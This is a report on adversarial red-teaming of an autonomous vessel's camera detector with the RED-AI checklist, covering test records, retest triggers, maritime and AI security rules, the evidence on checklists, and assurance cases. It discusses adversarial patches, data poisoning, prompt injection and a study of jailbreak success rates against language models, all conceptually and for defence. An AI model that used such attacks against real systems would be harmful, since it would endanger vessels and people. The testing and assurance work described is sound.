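Besides the items that RED-AI's reporting stage asks for, a finding needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test a year later. The entries below are for an invented patch test on a vessel like Bauza:

| What to record | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Hash of the model file, software version, camera and lens, confidence threshold of 0.3 |
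| Attacker's access | No access to the model's parameters or scores; patch designed on a public YOLOv8 model |
| Conditions | Low sun ahead, light rain, salt on the camera housing |
| Clean baseline | Detected the boat in time on 30 of 33 approaches without the patch |
| Attack result | Missed it on 5 of the 30 matching approaches with the patch: 17%, with a 95% interval of 7–34% |
| Control | A blank panel of the same size hid the boat on 1 of the same 30 |
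| False alarms | Two phantom contacts in six hours without an attack |
| Effect on the vessel | No stop command on any of the 5; the safety operator cut the throttle at 25 metres |
| Other safeguards | Radar tracked the boat each time, but the software had no rule for acting on it |
| Not tested | Night, rough sea and other types of boat |
| Evidence | Location of the video, sensor logs and command logs |
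| Fix and retest | Add an alarm for unmatched radar contacts; name of the person responsible and date of the retest |

The camera, the vessel and the other safeguards have separate rows because a single success rate can hide where the system failed, as Reifschneider points out about port defences. In the invented example, testers could also infer the fix from the radar row.

The full record would help an attacker, so the owner may need a shorter version to share with other operators. Reifschneider published his test software, settings and summarised results but withheld the trained models and detailed patch designs, so other researchers can check much of his method without being given a ready-to-use attack.

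### When to test again

RED-AI recommends periodic retesting, but a calendar alone is a poor guide. A vessel might receive a new model the week after its annual test. The owner can agree on a list of changes that trigger a retest sooner:

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New or retrained model | Different parameters can remove old weaknesses and create new ones | The clean baseline, then attacks redesigned for the new model |
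| New training data | The data may contain poison, or too few examples of some kinds of boat | Checks on the data's origin, then tests by type of boat |
| New or relocated sensor | The image, field of view or matching between sensors has changed | The baseline in poor weather, and tests with one sensor blocked or falsified |
| New operating area | Local boats, light and traffic may differ from those in the earlier tests | Recorded data from the new area, then a few approaches there |
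| Newly published attack | The earlier team could not have tried it | That attack, adapted to the vessel and its defences |

The team should also retest after a change to the response rule, because the change can make an attack easier even if the detector's scores stay the same. For small changes, the team can start with saved images and test at sea only if the results differ from earlier ones.

Comparing two versions of a system can be more efficient than testing the new one from scratch. Vatle and colleagues describe differential adaptive stress testing, which Mengshoel and others had developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software. It runs two systems side by side and searches for situations where one fails and the other does not. A ship owner could use it to look for collisions that an update introduced.

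Small samples make it hard to confirm that a fix worked. Suppose a patch hid 6 of 33 boats before an update and 2 of the same 33 afterwards. The confidence intervals, 9–34% and 2–20%, overlap a lot. Comparing the results boat by boat helps a little. Suppose four boats changed from hidden to visible and none changed the other way. Even if the update had no real effect, all four changes would go the same way about one time in eight. The team would need to test more boats before telling the owner that the fix had worked.

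## What maritime rules and AI security standards require

None of the main international rules for ships explicitly requires testing a vessel's AI with poisoned data or adversarial inputs. The MASS Code comes closest because its verification plan covers unexpected inputs. However, the Code is voluntary and leaves the choice of inputs to the ship's developer and flag state (the country that registers the ship). Some general AI security standards call for security testing of models, but these are also voluntary.

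### What the MASS Code asks for

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets goal-based rules for particular functions, such as navigation. Each chapter sets a goal, then functional requirements, then "expected performances" that different designs can meet in different ways. For example, the navigation system should continuously analyse its surroundings, but the Code gives no minimum rate for detecting small boats and no list of attacks the system should withstand.

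The provisions on cybersecurity, software and testing are also general, although IMO describes the part that contains them as prescriptive. The system-design clause on cybersecurity is one sentence long.

| Provision | What the Code asks for | Relevance to attacks on a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Measures against cyber risks on the ship and in the remote operations centre, including unauthorised access | Makes it harder to swap the model or alter the camera feed, but does nothing about a patch on another boat |
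| Data management | Accurate, intact, good-quality data | Could support checks on training images, though it does not mention them |
| Software | Tests of robustness throughout the software's life, and auditable data sources | Could include hostile conditions, and gives a reviewer grounds to ask where the images came from |
| Verification plan | Tests with incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing | The clearest opening for an adversarial test |
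| Surveys after changes | A further survey after software updates that may affect security or stability | Could prompt a retest when the owner installs a new model |

The verification plan's effectiveness depends on how testers interpret "unexpected". A tester might try only corrupted files or AIS messages with impossible positions, and never an image of a boat carrying an adversarial patch, because that image is valid input. The wording fits data poisoning even less well, because the only input involved is a trigger that the tester is unlikely to know.

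The company seeking approval writes the plan and the flag state approves it. Two countries could therefore approve similar ships after very different tests.

The Code also sets an overall standard that an autonomous ship should be at least as secure as a conventional one. IMO's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22* (2025), a submission whose sponsors included Canada, Indonesia and Japan, argued that autonomous ships would need stronger cybersecurity than traditional ships to be equally safe, because they have fewer people on board and rely more on networked systems. The same reasoning applies to a detector. A pattern computed to fool YOLOv8 doesn't fool a human lookout, so a ship that replaces the lookout with YOLOv8 needs protection against such patterns that a conventional ship doesn't need.

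Under the Code, operators should also keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's automated decisions. These logs would help investigators, but the Code does not specify that they include raw camera images, which an investigator would probably need to identify an adversarial patch.

### When the Code could become mandatory

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. IMO's working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

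Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice. In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to design this phase. IMO's safety committee will return to it on 14–18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The group's draft tasks include a reporting template. If the template has no place to record attacks on AI or adversarial test results, IMO will have little maritime evidence for a testing requirement in the mandatory Code.

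IMO is also considering a separate code on cybersecurity. IMO's *MSC 110th session* records that it endorsed the idea in June 2025, and a document from the Council of the EU sets out a proposal for a "Maritime Cyber Code". Both documents describe the code as non-mandatory.

IMO has also adopted a resolution to allow the VHF data exchange system (VDES) as an alternative to AIS, and expects the new rules to take effect on 1 January 2028. VDES addresses false messages by adding authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message. It will not protect a vessel from a ship that unknowingly broadcasts a spoofed satellite position, because that message would still pass authentication.

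### The classification societies' E26 and E27

Classification societies have their own binding requirements on cyber resilience. E26 covers the whole ship, and E27 covers the equipment that suppliers install on it. The societies published both in 2022 but withdrew that version of E26 before it took effect. The revised E26 applies to ships with building contracts signed on or after 1 July 2024. Ships ordered earlier can follow it voluntarily.

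IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (E26, 2022) applies to passenger ships on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on such voyages, and some offshore units. It is only guidance for warships, fishing vessels and smaller cargo ships, so it would not bind Bauza.

E26 requires a form of attack testing. Before the ship enters service, the company that integrated its systems has to test them while the classification society watches. The tests must include denial of service, to see whether the ship responds safely. The company also disconnects parts of the network from one another to check that each part still works. These tests show what happens when a computer stops responding, but they would not reveal a detector that runs normally and misses a boat.

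It is unclear whether E26 covers the detector. Its scope includes navigation systems that the law requires ships to carry, and computers used for steering and propulsion. A camera-based detector is not normally required equipment, but if it can stop the ship, an owner could reasonably treat it as part of the propulsion controls.

It is similarly unclear whether the definition of a cyber incident covers adversarial patches. The definition includes any "offensive manoeuvre" that targets or affects a computer system on board, which could include a patch on a passing boat. But its examples are unauthorised access and the misuse, modification, destruction or disclosure of information, and a patch involves no access to the ship's systems. The owner and the society should settle both points in writing before the tests begin.

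Data poisoning mostly falls outside E26 because the training images are stored ashore, often in a developer's cloud account. E27 extends to suppliers and, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *IACS adopts new requirements on cyber safety* (2022), includes requirements for how they design and develop new devices. Those requirements cover the security of the product and its software but do not include a test for poisoned training data.

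### Class guides and the US Coast Guard's rule

Individual classification societies also publish guides for autonomous vessels, including DNV in 2018 and ABS, an American society, in 2021. Both guides call for a description of how the vessel will operate, a risk assessment and tests of the functions that software takes over. A surveyor could use the risk assessment to ask for a test with adversarial patches, but whether that happens depends on the society and the project. An owner who wants to use approval as evidence about adversarial attacks should ask which attacks the surveyors saw tested.

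The US Coast Guard's legally binding rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, took effect in July 2025 and applies to many US-flagged vessels and to port and offshore facilities. Owners must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a security plan. They must also complete a penetration test when they renew the plan.

This is a firmer testing duty than anything in the MASS Code, but it concerns conventional security. A tester who gained access to the training images would not have to show that altering them changes what the detector detects. The rule also applies to the owner's systems, while the images may be stored on a supplier's systems.

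### Guidance written for AI

The UK's NCSC published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries. The guidelines advise developers to release a model only after an effective security evaluation, such as red teaming. The NCSC's machine-learning principles, which RED-AI uses for its reporting stage, advise developers to look for weaknesses specific to machine learning. Both documents are advisory, and neither defines a pass mark.

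The UK government turned much of this advice into a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and later a European standard, EN 304 223. In the standard's firmer wording, developers "shall" test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisation that operates the system "shall" test it before deployment. Threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning.

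Of the documents discussed here, the ETSI standard comes closest to requiring a red-team exercise. It applies to AI in general, including neural networks like Bauza's detector. But it doesn't specify a patch test, a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate, so a developer could meet the testing clause with a much weaker exercise than the Plymouth team's. The standard's requirements bind only organisations that adopt it or sign a contract that includes it.

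Two American documents help with planning, but neither is mandatory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, that classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, a patch that hides a boat is an evasion attack on the model's integrity. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers and red teams have used against AI. A team could use ATLAS in A.2 to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack, and NIST's terms to describe its results so that other teams understand them.

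### Why the EU AI Act barely reaches marine equipment

The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that names these attacks. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail. A manufacturer would struggle to show that such measures work without testing them.

However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 15 directly to marine equipment. Under Article 2, equipment covered by the EU's Marine Equipment Directive remains subject to that directive's own approval system. Article 105 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical specifications and testing standards for AI safety components in such equipment. Because this duty falls on the Commission, it will affect manufacturers only when a new specification appears.

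Manufacturers of marine equipment therefore have no fixed date from which they must prove that their detectors resist adversarial patches. The Act's start dates for high-risk systems do not set one, and the Act gives the Commission no deadline for writing a maritime specification.

This route may not cover some detectors either, because the directive applies to equipment that needs a flag state's approval under international conventions, and a camera-based detector may not need that approval. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for shipping. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, which would cover a naval craft like Bauza.

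### Defence programmes

Naval vessels fall outside most of these rules, so any requirement to test their AI must come from each navy's own policies and contracts, many of which are not public. The best-documented relevant programme is SABER, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions by combining adversarial patterns with cyberattacks and electronic warfare.

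SABER is closer to the Plymouth team's work than any of the rules, because its teams attack whole systems in the field. However, DARPA's initial plans for SABER focused on ground vehicles and aircraft. SABER is also a research programme, so USV builders have no obligations under it.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | What it covers | Does it ask for adversarial testing of the model? |
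| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASS Code | Voluntary; mandatory version planned for 2032 | Autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships | Not by name, but "unexpected inputs" could include it |
| E26 | Binding for classed ships of the listed types ordered from July 2024 | Cyber resilience of the whole ship | No; requires denial-of-service tests |
| E27 | Binding alongside E26 | Equipment and its suppliers | No |
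| Class guides | Depend on the society and the contract | Approval of autonomous functions | Depends on the agreed test plan |
| US Coast Guard rule | Binding US law | Many US-flagged vessels, and port and offshore facilities | No; requires conventional penetration tests |
| NCSC guidelines and principles | Voluntary | AI development in general | Recommended, with red teaming as an example |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract includes it | AI models and systems in general | Requires security testing but leaves the attacks open |
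| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Terms for attacks and defences | No; describes the attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Known techniques for attacking AI | No; helps testers choose attacks |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law, but indirect for marine equipment | High-risk AI | Requires protective measures, which do not yet apply directly to ships |
| DARPA SABER | Research programme | Military AI systems | Carries out such tests but obliges nobody else to |

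### Putting an adversarial test into an approval

The owner of a cargo ship can include adversarial tests in the verification plan without waiting for a mandatory Code. The plan is a practical place for them because the flag state has to approve it and then sees the results. The owner could list a patch test and a false-signal test under "unexpected inputs" and use the ETSI standard to justify them.

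The plan should state what access the attacker has, the number of approaches and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, a single approach with one old patch would satisfy the plan. For poisoning, the plan could require records of where the training images came from, and a trial in which the team poisons a copy of the dataset to test whether the developer's checks detect the tampering.

Under the Code, simulation can support full-scale tests but should not replace them, so results from recorded images would not be enough on their own. The tests also should not create new hazards, which favours precautions like the Plymouth team's manual throttle. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship operate in a specified area for a specified period while testing continues, and the red team could run its approaches during that time.

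If a vessel falls outside the Code, as Bauza does, the buyer can require the same test in the purchase contract. This is probably the quickest route for any owner, because the supplier must then deliver the test results whatever IMO decides in 2030.

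## What a completed checklist can and cannot show

Suppose a contract requires a red-team exercise, and the supplier delivers a USV with every item on the RED-AI checklist ticked. The buyer can learn from the ticks which subjects someone considered, but not whether the vessel would detect a fishing boat with an adversarial patch on its wheelhouse.

### What checklists do well

People skip steps they know well, especially under time pressure. A red team that has spent a week designing patches could easily forget to ask who has access to the training data, and the RED-AI checklist includes that question. The list also helps the owner and the testers agree on the scope before anyone goes to sea, and another team can work through the same items after the next model update.

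A checklist may help most in organisations with no AI security specialists. A ferry company could ask its supplier the questions in A.2, though it would still have to hire someone to carry out the attacks in A.3.

Surgeons have tested checklists much more thoroughly than red teams have. The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008, and the results have varied:

| Where hospitals used it | Result |
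| --- | --- |
| Pilot study at eight sites around the world | 36% fewer complications, and a similar fall in deaths |
| South Carolina, with a sustained statewide programme | 22% lower mortality |
| Scotland, as part of a national safety programme | 36.6% lower mortality |
| Ontario, with a rapid rollout and little organised support | No statistically significant improvement |

The Scottish figure comes from *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, and the others from Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*. Scotland's non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, so something specific to surgery probably helped, but the rest of the safety programme may also have contributed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.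 Turley and colleagues associate the better outcomes with strong, sustained implementation, which suggests that handing out a checklist is not enough.

The effect of checklists on omissions is easier to measure in simulated emergencies. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites an experiment in which surgical teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps without a checklist and 6% with one. In *Quality Evaluation of a Checklist for Intubation Preparation in Graduate Medical Education*, trainee doctors preparing to insert a breathing tube completed an average of only 22 of 42 steps with a checklist, compared with 14 without. The checklist made no measurable difference to their choice of drugs or doses.

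Simulator studies may also overstate the benefit of checklists. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial in the staff's own workplaces, found no significant effect from checklists. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76% of the time, and they cannot learn how to use one from a reminder to give adrenaline.

### A checklist against a plain instruction

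The experiment closest to RED-AI's purpose comes from software development. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review code that contained two planted vulnerabilities. One group heard nothing about security. The researchers told the other three groups to look for security problems, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well. One checklist was general, while the other had seven items, all relevant to the code. The table combines the results for both vulnerabilities, so each developer counts twice:

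| Instructions | Vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- |
| Review the code | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Review it for security | 44 of 82 (54%) |
| Review it for security, with a general checklist | 36 of 70 (51%) |
| Review it for security, with a tailored checklist | 47 of 82 (57%) |

Telling people to look for security problems made a large difference, but giving them checklists added no measurable benefit. If the same is true of AI red teams, much of RED-AI's value may come from getting owners to have their AI attacked at all.

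The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the checklists, though. It had between 35 and 41 developers in each of these groups, and would have needed about 140 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% for a single vulnerability. A vessel's AI, with its data, suppliers, sensors and remote operator, also has more parts than one code change, so a team has more opportunities to forget something.

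### Items without a pass mark

Seven items in RED-AI's section on deployed systems begin "Test and collect results from". The item on evasion adds only "evasion attacks", so a team can tick it after trying one old patch on one photograph or after a month of testing at sea, whatever the results. Walter and colleagues' poisoning test completes the item on poisoning even though the USV hit another vessel. Other items are questions, such as whether the AI has any defences. For Bauza the answer was no, and that also completes the item.

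RED-AI has no pass marks partly because it is meant for many kinds of AI, and a threshold that suits a slow research boat could be wrong for a passenger ferry. This is a good reason to leave pass marks out of a general checklist, but the owner and the team can still agree on them in A.1, before anyone knows the results.

For a USV that relies on a camera when its link is down, they might rewrite the evasion item like this (all the numbers are invented):

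| Part | Rewritten item |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker | Has no access to the vessel's model; designs patches on a public YOLOv8 and can fix one of up to two square metres to a boat |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, waves of up to one metre, a fishing boat 8–12 metres long, and the USV travelling at 5 knots with its link down |
| What counts as a failure | The software has not commanded a stop by the time the boat is 80 metres away, which is twice the USV's stopping distance |
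| Number of trials | 93 approaches with the patch that did best in earlier tests, spread over several weeks |
| Threshold | No more than one failure |
| Action on failure | The USV stops whenever its link drops, until the supplier has fixed the detector and the vessel has passed a new test |

A vessel that passes supports a specific claim, which is that this patch would prevent a timely stop on fewer than 5% of approaches in these conditions. If the true failure rate were 5% and the approaches were independent, the chance of passing would be:

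0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. A shorter test of 59 approaches with no failures allowed would protect the buyer equally well, but a good supplier would fail it more often. A vessel with a true failure rate of 1% would fail the shorter test about 45% of the time and the longer one about 24%.

Every late stop counts as a failure here, even if glare caused it, because the boat is in danger either way. To find out what to fix, the team would still need to run matching approaches without the patch. At 15 minutes per approach, the two sets would take about 47 hours.

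A 5% failure rate may be far too high for a busy harbour. The buyer or the flag state can object to that figure if it is written down, but not if the checklist shows only a tick.

### Dropped items and new attacks

RED-AI's introduction to the checklist sensibly advises that it "should be tailored for each evaluation". For example, one item suggests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Testing this on Bauza's detector would waste time because the detector reads no text.

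However, a tester can use the same freedom to drop the difficult items. Testing a printed patch at sea takes two boats, a crew and good weather. A supplier that is paying for the exercise therefore has a reason to call the test irrelevant, and the finished checklist would look just as complete without it.

Surgical teams have tailored their checklists in helpful and doubtful ways. Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators in five countries. Some teams had added items after mistakes such as operating on the wrong side of a patient. A team in New Zealand had removed a question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, because one person already had that job and staff found the question "a little bit offensive". The team may have been right, but the person responsible can still forget the check. On a vessel, the equivalent would be skipping the questions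 about training data because the supplier has a security department.

A simple safeguard is to keep each dropped item on the list with a reason, and to have someone other than the tester approve the omission. Walter and colleagues recorded their reasons for dropping model extraction and inversion, so a reader can disagree with them.

A checklist can also become outdated. RED-AI advises testers to check threat intelligence, meaning current reports of attackers' methods, before they begin. It also includes an item for relevant new attacks and ends by recommending periodic retesting. These measures are good if owners follow them, but surgical teams often use the same checklist for years without revising it. Threat intelligence also can't cover unreported attacks, and an attacker with a reliable way to hide a boat has little reason to publish it.

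### How much depends on the tester

A checklist can remind testers to try something, but they still have to know how to do it. One developer in the code-review experiment had a security checklist and still accepted MD5, an outdated way of protecting stored passwords, explaining, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A tester who didn't notice the error in RED-AI's printed formula for patches could build a useless patch and report that the vessel had resisted the attack.

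Results also depend on the team's access to the model, which RED-AI handles better than it handles skill. The owner and the team agree on access in A.1, and the checklist has separate items for open-box and closed-box attacks.

Recent research on red teaming for generative AI, such as chatbots, describes similar problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has not agreed on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some researchers worry it can be more for show than for protection. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses the criticism that red teaming can become "security theater" because organisations can adjust it to fit their own idea of the threat. *Organization Matters* (2025) identifies unclear procedures and limited collaboration between red teamers and subject experts as unresolved problems. For a vessel, poor collaboration could mean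 that the people who design the patches never talk to a seafarer about how fishing boats approach.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the wording of a red team's instructions matters. Across the 228 earlier exercises and methods they compared, the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used these 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five language models.

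When the instructions included examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the five originals, because the researchers didn't add or remove the examples themselves. They did vary the kind of harm deliberately, and it seems to have mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their statistical model, changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by 1.31.

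These percentages don't apply to a ship's detector, which can't refuse a request as a language model can, but the problem of wording probably does. RED-AI's evasion item leaves the instructions to the tester, so one team might tick it after trying to hide boats and another after trying to make the detector report boats that aren't there. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and recommend publishing the instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results.

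The rewritten item has the opposite weakness, because a team told to hide a fishing boat in daylight may never discover that the detector also misses kayaks. An owner could reserve part of the test time for a search with no set target.

### One team and one vessel

Walter and colleagues call RED-AI "highly effective" because they found numerous vulnerabilities in Bauza with it. But they wrote the checklist, ran the exercise and judged the result, and one of them appears to have built the module under attack. They also revised the checklist during the trials, so Bauza was not a fresh test of it, and the checklist would naturally seem good at finding that boat's weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the results in detail because the supporting data is confidential.

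No comparable team attacked Bauza without the checklist, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The Plymouth researchers had already published work on adversarial attacks against autonomous vessels, so they would probably have tried poisoning and patches anyway. Their results are good evidence that Bauza had serious weaknesses and that skilled people can work with RED-AI, but not that the checklist led the researchers to those weaknesses.

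In the team's defence, the paper presents Bauza as a test of whether the framework is practical outside a laboratory, and few AI security studies include a collision at sea. A navy has good reasons to keep details of its vessels private. The checklist may well have helped the team find less striking problems, such as the missing software record, that a specialist in adversarial patches could easily overlook. The team's later use of RED-AI on its sensor-fusion design is a second useful case, although it comes from the same researchers.

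A fairer trial could use the same design as the code-review experiment. The organisers would plant weaknesses in a simulated vessel, tell every team to attack its AI, and give RED-AI to half of them at random. Judges who didn't know which teams had the checklist would count the weaknesses each team found. The vessel would be fictional, so the organisers could publish everything.

### From a list to an argument

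An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The University of York's AMLAS method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. For a USV with only a camera, the stages would raise questions like these:

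| Stage | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | What must the detector do to prevent a collision, given that no other sensor can correct it? |
| Requirements | How far away must it detect a boat, and how reliably? |
| Data | Do the images include small boats, low sun and a salty lens? |
| Learning | Why did the developers choose this model, and did it meet the requirements in their own tests? |
| Verification | Does it meet them on images that the developers have never seen? |
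| Deployment | Does it still work on the vessel's own camera and computer, and who will notice if conditions change? |

The developers have to turn each requirement into something measurable and check it at least once. One of the guidance's examples is to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. That number is only an illustration, but it gives the requirement a pass mark, which RED-AI's items lack.

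An assurance case also makes some gaps harder to hide. Suppose Bauza's owner claims that the vessel will not hit another boat while its link is down. The patch test supports part of that claim, but the claim also depends on nobody having tampered with the training images, and without access logs the owner has little evidence that nobody did. Someone using the checklist could assess how the data was stored, note that there were no logs, and tick the item. In the assurance case, the main claim would remain unsupported until the owner found other evidence or narrowed it.

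AMLAS is a safety method that includes security requirements only where they affect safety. A patch that hides a boat clearly affects safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting test data with an "adversarial mindset", but its worked example is a detector for road signs, and the difficult images it describes show natural problems such as fog and poor light. A developer could follow that example closely and never test a patch. RED-AI could supply the missing attacks, while AMLAS would require the developer to explain what the results prove.

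Paterson and colleagues accept that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems, so their method also covers monitoring after deployment. In a thesis on maritime autonomy, Twomey argues for a structured safety case instead of rule-based compliance, partly because the systems that control a crewless vessel are spread across several places and legal jurisdictions.

### How an assurance case can mislead

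People who write a safety case usually want the system approved and start from the conclusion that it is safe, so they may stop looking once they have evidence that supports this conclusion. One remedy is to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For the patch claim, a defeater might be that an attacker could steal the real model, or that the team tested only on calm days.

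The search for defeaters can go wrong in the same way. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that unstated assumptions can create false confidence, and that without a systematic process, confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise can make the search superficial. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers have difficulty checking them. It proposes a standard card for recording each one. The card may well help, but a hurried team can fill it in carelessly too. A better protection is to have someone outside the project, ideally the red team, write some of the defeaters.

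The work required is another difficulty. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the method produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. That could be too much for the owner of a small research boat, who might write a full argument only for the few claims that affect collisions.

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue that AMLAS is still evolving and does not yet suit the highest levels of assurance, which they think autonomous vessels need. They are safety consultants with their own approach to promote, but they still regard safety cases as the foundation. They would add evidence from established engineering standards and increase a vessel's autonomy in steps as the evidence grows. A USV's owner could first let the detector take over only in quiet, open water,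 then extend this to a harbour entrance after the vessel had passed the patch test there.
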